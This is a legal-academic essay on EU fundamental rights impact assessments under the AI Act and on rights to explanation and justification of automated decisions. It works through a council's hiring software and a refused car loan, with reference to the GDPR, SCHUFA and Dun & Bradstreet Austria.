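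They propose to measure interferences instead. An interference is any effect on a right, and it can be more or less serious. Staring at someone in a crowd slightly interferes with their private life. Filming them there is more serious, filming them in their living room through an open window is more serious still, and filming them on the toilet is about as serious as an interference can be. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), on the retention of communications data, when it said that judging whether a restriction is justified involves "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

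Malgieri and Santos put violations at the far end of this scale, but whether an interference is a violation also depends on its justification. A prison sentence after a fair trial restricts liberty far more than an hour of unlawful detention, but only the detention is a violation. The Court measures how serious a restriction is so that it can weigh that against the reasons for it. A deployer therefore still has to ask whether the law permits an interference, whether it has rated the interference as severe or mild.

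### A city council's hiring software

Malgieri and Santos assess severity by three factors: how serious the breach of law is in itself, how people perceive it, and how it affects their lives. The deployer rates each factor low, medium or high. Suppose a city council plans to use software that ranks job applicants, and expects 4,000 applications a year. The council tests the software on old applications and finds that it ranks women and people with foreign surnames below equally qualified candidates.

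The council would start with the law. Ranking people lower because of their sex or ethnic origin breaches the EU's equality directives, which give effect to the Charter's ban on discrimination. Malgieri and Santos next ask whether lawmakers have indicated how serious such a breach is. The GDPR does this by setting a basic maximum fine of €10 million for some infringements and €20 million for others, but many laws have no such ranking. The council would also consider how long the breach would last, how many people it could affect, whether it could be undone, and whether it would break several laws. Unfair use of the applicants' data would probably breach the GDPR too.

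The method draws on Malgieri's work on vulnerability by treating a breach as more serious when there is an imbalance of power. Malgieri and Santos mention employees, pupils and patients, and a job applicant's position is much like an employee's. The council would probably rate most of these factors high.

Then it would look at perceptions. For society as a whole, it could use surveys, academic research and expert opinion on discrimination in hiring. For the groups concerned, it could ask women's and migrants' organisations. It could also show the results to a sample of likely applicants and ask for their individual views. The answers could differ. An organisation that has handled discrimination complaints for decades may see a familiar and serious wrong, while an applicant who has never been told how software ranked her may have no strong view.

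The last and most concrete group of factors covers money, time, well-being (including health, lost opportunities and social standing), the number of people harmed, and how far the council could repair the harm. An applicant with another offer might lose an afternoon, while an unemployed applicant might lose several months of wages. Malgieri and Santos use a very similar hiring system as an example and write that the loss of employment "might be fully recovered", which seems optimistic unless the job is still open.

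In another of their hiring examples, a company with 50 employees discriminates against female candidates. Their calculation measures the scope of the breach by the share of the workforce that the policy affects, so 20% would mean about ten employees. This leaves out the main victims, the women the company turned away, because they are not in its workforce. A council that copied the calculation would underestimate its own breach.

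The council would end up with mostly high ratings. It already knows that it may not discriminate, so the ratings are more useful for choosing safeguards. Discrimination is much harder to remedy once someone else has the job, so the council should check each shortlist before the interviews and not rely on an audit at the end of the year.

### What the method leaves open

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Malgieri and Santos deal only with severity. They argue that an assessor has to know what might happen before estimating how likely it is, and that existing work on likelihood is more precise. The first point is sound. The second holds for the council, which can measure how often its software ranks women too low, but much less for a rare failure in a new system. A deployer with a limited budget also can't set priorities by severity alone,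 since it might spend everything on preventing a severe but extremely unlikely harm.

They also give no rule for combining the ratings. They describe the parameters as "cumulative and additive", but insist that severity is not a mathematical calculation and that a person must judge the interference as a whole. This is reasonable, since a formula would make the result look more exact than it is. Adding up the ratings would also count some things twice, because reversibility appears once for the breach and once for its consequences, and the number of people also appears twice. But without a rule, two councils could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether to use the software. The method sets out what makes an interference severe, which Malgieri's earlier account of vulnerability did not, but it still lacks the threshold that Faisal found missing from that account.

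The reliance on existing rules is harder to defend. Malgieri and Santos say a risk to a right is present when a practice might infringe clear rules in legislation or case law. They chose this test because ideas of dignity differ between people and over time, and the law at least settles some of them. But new technology often causes problems where no clear rule exists yet. Suppose the council's software ranks down people who apply from old, cheap phones. The EU's equality directives do not cover poverty, so the council might find no obvious infringement to rate. Malgieri and Santos say their list of parameters is open and that society's perceptions can help where legislation does not identify a violation. But they define those perceptions as views of how serious an infringement is, so it's unclear how an assessment would begin when no infringement has been identified.

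A group's perceptions can overstate or understate a risk. Malgieri and Santos accept that prejudice and misinformation distort public opinion, and that a group's view may be unreasonable. They also cite the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which warns against treating perceptions as decisive. For example, people may feel safe because a platform says it anonymises their data, when others can still re-identify them. Malgieri and Santos would have social scientists check whether a group's perceptions are reasonable. But they concede that calling in experts may only pass the difficulty to someone else and can disguise political choices as science.

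The European Court of Human Rights gives Malgieri and Santos some support, since it considers both an applicant's perception and what is objectively at stake when it decides whether a complaint is serious enough to hear. But the Court has an actual applicant, while a FRIA must be done before a system is first used. Malgieri and Santos admit that individual perceptions can then be studied only through stand-ins. Group views are the stronger part of this tier, because organisations that represent the groups already exist and can be consulted. Consulting them also provides some of the participation that Article 27 left out.

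### Mantelero's four levels

Mantelero, who launched the 2023 letter with Malgieri, has put more weight on experts. At an FRA meeting in October 2024, he stressed the importance of expert-based assessment, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). His paper *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) had already set out the main elements of a model template. It divides severity into the gravity of the expected harm and the effort needed to overcome it. Malgieri and Santos accept both, but complain that "gravity" is nearly a synonym for severity and that Mantelero does not explain in enough detail how to assess it.

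His approach has since reached the Commission's research department. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a note for scientists who apply for EU funding and for the experts who review their projects, and it states that it is not official EU guidance. Each right gets a rating of low, medium, high or very high, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The rating combines the probability of harm with its reach, its gravity and the difficulty of repairing it. The method uses no numeric score and does not average across rights, so mild effects on several rights cannot offset a grave effect on another.

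Using Mantelero's scale, the city council would rate non-discrimination separately from data protection. Its test results would raise the likelihood of discrimination to high or very high, a step that Malgieri and Santos do not cover. The council would also have far fewer boxes to fill in, which matters in an office without a human rights lawyer. It would still have to decide how grave the discrimination is, but Malgieri and Santos's lists of factors would help with that, so the two methods fit together fairly well.

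In his note, Mantelero also responds to organisations that would rather extend a DPIA. He accepts that a DPIA should already consider other rights, but finds that in practice assessors pay them limited attention and justify their decisions using the categories of data protection law. The council, for example, could assess in detail how long it stores CVs but barely consider whom it rejects.

Practical tools are starting to appear. The Catalan data protection authority has released free desktop software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides an assessment into five phases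 and warns against treating it as a checklist.

### The postponement and the Commission's draft template

Deployers were due to start carrying out FRIAs in August 2026, but the EU has since moved the date to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) identifies the law that made the change as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The council could therefore introduce its hiring software now without a FRIA, although equality law and the GDPR already apply.

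The AI Office published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It prepared the draft with input from FRA, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they need it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the template on one of their own systems. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked in April 2025 for meaningful public consultation on the template, and the Commission has at least partly followed that advice.

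The template matters more than any scholar's method because deployers will have to use it. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), which requires deployers to identify who is likely to be affected and the "specific risks of harm" to them. Malgieri and Santos consider this language too narrow. A council that took it literally could list lost wages and distress and stop there. Article 27(1) also does not mention degrees of severity or consultation with affected people, so the AI Office would have to add these through questions and guidance. It could do so without new legislation, for example by asking deployers whom they consulted and why they rated an effect as they did. Making consultation compulsory would require new legislation, since the legislators left that duty out of Article 27.

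## Explaining and justifying automated decisions

A deployer carries out a FRIA before its system makes decisions about people. Malgieri has spent longer studying what people can demand after a decision, and whether an explanation is enough.

Suppose a woman applies online for an €8,000 loan to buy a car. The bank's website requests her score from a credit agency and refuses her within seconds because the score is below the bank's cut-off. Nobody tells her that her score is low mainly because she has moved house three times in two years.

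### The dispute of 2017

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

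Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman were the first to derive a right to explanation from these articles, according to *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023). In 2017 the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision. The bank could tell the woman before she applies what kinds of data go into a score and how the score affects loans. It could tell her that her three moves led to the refusal only after the decision, and the researchers argued that the GDPR does not require this second kind of explanation.

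Wachter and colleagues rejected each possible legal basis for a right to an explanation in the GDPR. Article 22(3) lists the minimum safeguards, and an explanation is not among them. Articles 13 and 14 require information when a company collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. In their view, Article 15, the right of access, covers only how the system works, as its predecessor in the 1995 directive did. Their best evidence is probably the drafting history, in which Parliament proposed a binding right to an explanation and the negotiators moved it into the recitals. But Wachter and colleagues accepted that courts might later read an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires. Their point about timing is weaker for Article 15, because a person can ask for access after a decision as well as before it.

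Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé answered in the same journal later that year with *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and concluded that "meaningful information" must make an algorithm legible. Legibility combines transparency with comprehensibility, so that a person can understand the data and the algorithm on her own. Neither the agency's source code nor a leaflet about "many factors" would be enough for the woman, because she could not understand the code and the leaflet would reveal almost nothing.

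Legibility covers the algorithm's "architecture", or how it works, and its "implementation", or how an organisation uses it. The woman could therefore ask how changes of address affect the score, where the bank sets its cut-off and what follows from a low score. Malgieri and Comandé proposed a test that companies could use to check whether their information meets this standard. They also interpreted "solely" automated to include decisions in which a human is only nominally involved, so the bank could not avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm".

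Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, took a similar position without using the term "legibility". They acknowledged that no single provision creates a right to explanation but argued that the GDPR's text on meaningful information gives the right substance. Legibility seems more demanding, since the person must be able to understand the information without help. Malgieri and Comandé note that some machine-learning systems may be unintelligible even to the company using them. On a strict reading, a bank could not use such a system for loans, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the word "meaningful".

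### What national laws added

Member states that authorise automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR must provide safeguards. In *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States* (2019), Malgieri surveyed the national laws implementing the GDPR and found that only nine countries had specific rules on these decisions. Most repeated the three safeguards in Article 22(3), but he singled out a few as innovative. France and Hungary gave people a right to an explanation, or legibility, of algorithmic decisions. Ireland and the United Kingdom, which was still a member, set out a procedure for human intervention, including notification and reasons if the controller rejected a challenge. Slovenia required a form of human rights impact assessment.

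The woman's rights would therefore have depended on where she lived. In France, she could have asked a private lender for the rules behind the processing and the main features of how they were applied, except legally protected secrets. In most other countries, she would have had to rely on the disputed articles of the GDPR. The survey covered statutory requirements and did not check whether lenders met them, but it showed that legislators could write an explanation duty where the GDPR left one out.

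### Explanations from an impact assessment

Even a good individual explanation covers only the woman's own case. She cannot see from her own file whether frequent movers are disproportionately recent migrants, or women who have left violent partners. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, argue that the debate about a right to explanation had become too narrow for this reason. The GDPR combines individual rights with duties to manage whole systems, and Kaminski and Malgieri use the DPIA to connect the two.

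A lender that scores applicants automatically will normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri want it to also use the DPIA to produce explanations at several levels. The lender would publish general information about the algorithm, explain how the algorithm affects different groups, and give each applicant a legal justification of the decision about her. An applicant who has moved three times would learn that the score uses address history, that it rates tenants and recent arrivals lower on average, and why the lender believes it is allowed to count her moves against her. Kaminski and Malgieri describe the process as circular, so what people report about individual decisions should inform the next version of the assessment.

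Kaminski and Malgieri also treat the DPIA as one of the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires. On this reading, a lender with a poor assessment could be in breach of Article 22 as well as Article 35. The main difficulty is that the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs. A lender that finds a problem in how its system treats recent migrants has a reason to keep the group explanation to itself. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that DPIAs have shortcomings and call for a model algorithmic impact assessment. A model assessment would make DPIAs easier to compare but would not by itself make anyone publish them.

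### Making the company prove its case first

Even if the bank explains perfectly that it refused the woman the loan because she had moved three times, it can go on treating frequent movers the same way. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) argue that a company should have to justify its system as well as explain it. They propose that high-risk models be presumed unlawful until their developers show otherwise. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, also wrote *The Black Box Society*, an influential book on secret algorithms.

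An explanation covers the logic of a decision, and a justification also covers why that logic is correct, lawful and fair. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making justification a condition of a licence. Before selling its score, the credit agency would have to satisfy a public authority that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. It would have to show, for example, that frequent moves predict missed payments, that the score does not unlawfully disadvantage migrants, and that people can correct a wrong address. The justification, or a summary of it, would be public, and the authority would reconsider the risks periodically.

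They have several reasons for not leaving this to individuals. A person with a job and a family cannot check thousands of companies, and consent means little once a technology is nearly unavoidable. They also think it may be nearly impossible to give specific reasons for the decisions of some deep-learning systems. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further, arguing that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different. This is less of a problem for credit scoring than for, say, medical imaging, since many credit scores come from fairly simple models in which each factor adds or subtracts points. But even a simple model can be unfair, so the case for requiring justification also applies to models that are easy to explain.

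The most obvious objections to licensing concern cost and regulators' capacity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that the AI Act requires. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that licensing may not seem practical to administer now. They would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for instance systems that affect more than a million people, and use licence fees to fund the regulators. Fees would help pay salaries, but training experts in credit modelling would still take time, and a regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to refuse licences.

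Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. In the 2022 paper, Malgieri and Pasquale would extend the requirements to smaller firms "only gradually (if at all)". This addresses the worry about competition well, but it leaves some people less protected. If the woman's score came from an agency with records on 900,000 people, a threshold of one million would exempt that agency from licensing, although the refusal would hurt her just as much.

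Delay is harder to deal with. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some wrongs are too serious to compensate afterwards, and that acting late does harm of its own. When the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, many users who had come to depend on them were distressed. They think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have avoided the dilemma. This argument is persuasive for a new kind of product, but less so for a credit score that its developer updates several times a year. If the agency built a fairer version that ignored address changes, the woman would have to wait for that version to be licensed too.

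The AI Act also requires checks before a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, reaches the market. Like the FRIA, these checks will apply from December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The provider must manage risks, check the system's data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. But for credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the system first.

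Malgieri and Pasquale argued that the draft Act's list of high-risk uses was too rigid, and that the draft had no general fairness principle and no duty to publish the justification. These criticisms still mostly apply, so an agency could document its use of address history thoroughly without ever explaining to the public why that use is fair.

### Trade secrets and the price of data

The agency will probably reply that the weight it gives each factor is a trade secret. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but companies may not use them to refuse all information. According to its recitals, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive should not affect people's right of access to their data. Malgieri and Comandé infer from EU law a general preference for data protection rights, which should limit the effect of trade secrets without removing it. The agency therefore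 cannot withhold everything, but these sources don't set an exact line between what it must reveal and what it may keep secret.

Malgieri had approached the problem through data ownership in 2016. He sorted personal data by how closely they relate to the customer: data she provides, data that a company observes or infers about her present life, and predictions about her. In the loan case, these would be the income she entered, her address history and her score. A company adds more of its own work at each step, so it has a stronger claim to secrecy for a score than for an income figure. But the woman was refused the loan because of her score, so she most needs to know how the agency produced it.

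The licensing proposal is another way to balance these interests. An authority would examine the full justification, and the public would see at least a summary. The agency could then keep its exact formula from competitors and still let the authority check whether it is lawful.

In "Pricing privacy" (2018), Malgieri and Bart Custers, a fellow legal scholar at Leiden, consider whether people should also have a right to know what their data are worth. Companies already treat customer data as an asset, but people tend to underestimate the value of their data, and seeing a price might make them more aware of their power. Malgieri and Custers review several ways of calculating a price to show that it can be done. They reject schemes that let users either pay money or provide data instead, as incompatible with EU data protection law. They do not go as far as recommending the right itself, because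 the practical, moral and cognitive problems need more research. For example, if the woman learned that the agency had earned 40 cents from her score, she might conclude that her data hardly matter, even though they had kept her from getting a car. The price also would not help her contest the refusal.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice has since decided two cases much like hers. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would lack the information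 to give one.

This fits Malgieri and Comandé's broad reading of "solely", though the Court reached the result differently, by treating the agency's score as the decision. The woman with the car loan can therefore take her questions to the agency. Her position would be worse if a bank employee had actually weighed the score against other evidence. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that Article 22 does not apply when an employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation but does more than rubber-stamp it.

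*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of her credit score. The Court held that Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The agency does not have to disclose the algorithm, and it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome. For the car loan, that could mean telling the woman she would have qualified if she had moved once instead of three times.

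The ruling mostly vindicates Malgieri and Comandé. The Court read Article 15 together with the right to contest in Article 22 and concluded that the explanation concerns what actually happened to the person's data, comes after the decision, and must be intelligible. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes more cautiously that the ruling "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation. Many lawyers had expected the Court to require less. Sousa e Silva (2025) writes in *The Artificial Intelligence Act* that most authors seemed to agree that the GDPR required only a statement of a decision's basic criteria and parameters.

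But the Court required less than full legibility. A person who knows that two fewer moves would have got her the loan still doesn't know how the model weighs everything else. The idea of explaining decisions through such changes also owes much to Wachter and Mittelstadt, who proposed it with Chris Russell soon after the 2017 dispute as a way to avoid opening the "black box". The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had suggested more detail. According to HSF Kramer's *AG opinion Balancing automated decision making, trade secrets and EU GDPR*, his list included the factors taken into account, their weights, and the reasons for the outcome.

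The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to refuse access. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, so an automatic exception elsewhere, such as a broad reading of the French exception, would probably fail too. A company that relies on a trade secret must instead give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, call this approach "authority-mediated". Like the licensing proposal, it lets an official see what the public cannot, but it starts only after someone has been refused and has complained. It also adds work for the authorities whose capacity Malgieri and Pasquale already doubted.

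### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains the explicit right to an explanation that the GDPR lacked. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for the right.

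Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help the woman if a loan officer had genuinely considered her score before refusing her. But its third paragraph, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows, limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR covers most fully automated refusals. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, therefore describes Article 86 as complementary protection.

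Kaminski and Malgieri (2026) devote a chapter to the new right in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*. Their earlier work suggests a demanding standard, because they tie individual explanations to a legal justification of the decision. Malgieri and Pasquale likewise write that explanations should enable people to contest decisions. On that view, the bank could not satisfy Article 86 by telling the woman that "an AI score contributed to the outcome", and would have to tell her about the moves and why they counted. The phrase "main elements of the decision" can be read this way, but it is harder to find in it a duty to justify those elements. Article 86 also gives her no right to contest the decision or to have a human review it.

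Her bank may not know the answer in any case. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises Article 86 for overlooking how developers and deployers share responsibility. The bank must explain the decision, but the agency knows how the score works. The Court tried to close a similar gap in *SCHUFA*. The Act does require providers to give deployers instructions for interpreting a system's output, so a bank should at least insist on usable reasons when it buys scores.

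It is also unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties attached to them are postponed to December 2027, but Article 86 is not, so she could argue that the right already exists. The bank would answer that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

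The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is less well known but may be more useful for this loan. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers creditworthiness assessments that involve any automated processing of personal data. It entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and lets her express her view and ask for a review of the decision. She could ask a bank employee to look at her three moves again, whether or not a human took part in the original refusal. The directive does not guarantee that the employee will decide differently, and it gives no equivalent rights to applicants rejected for a job or a flat.
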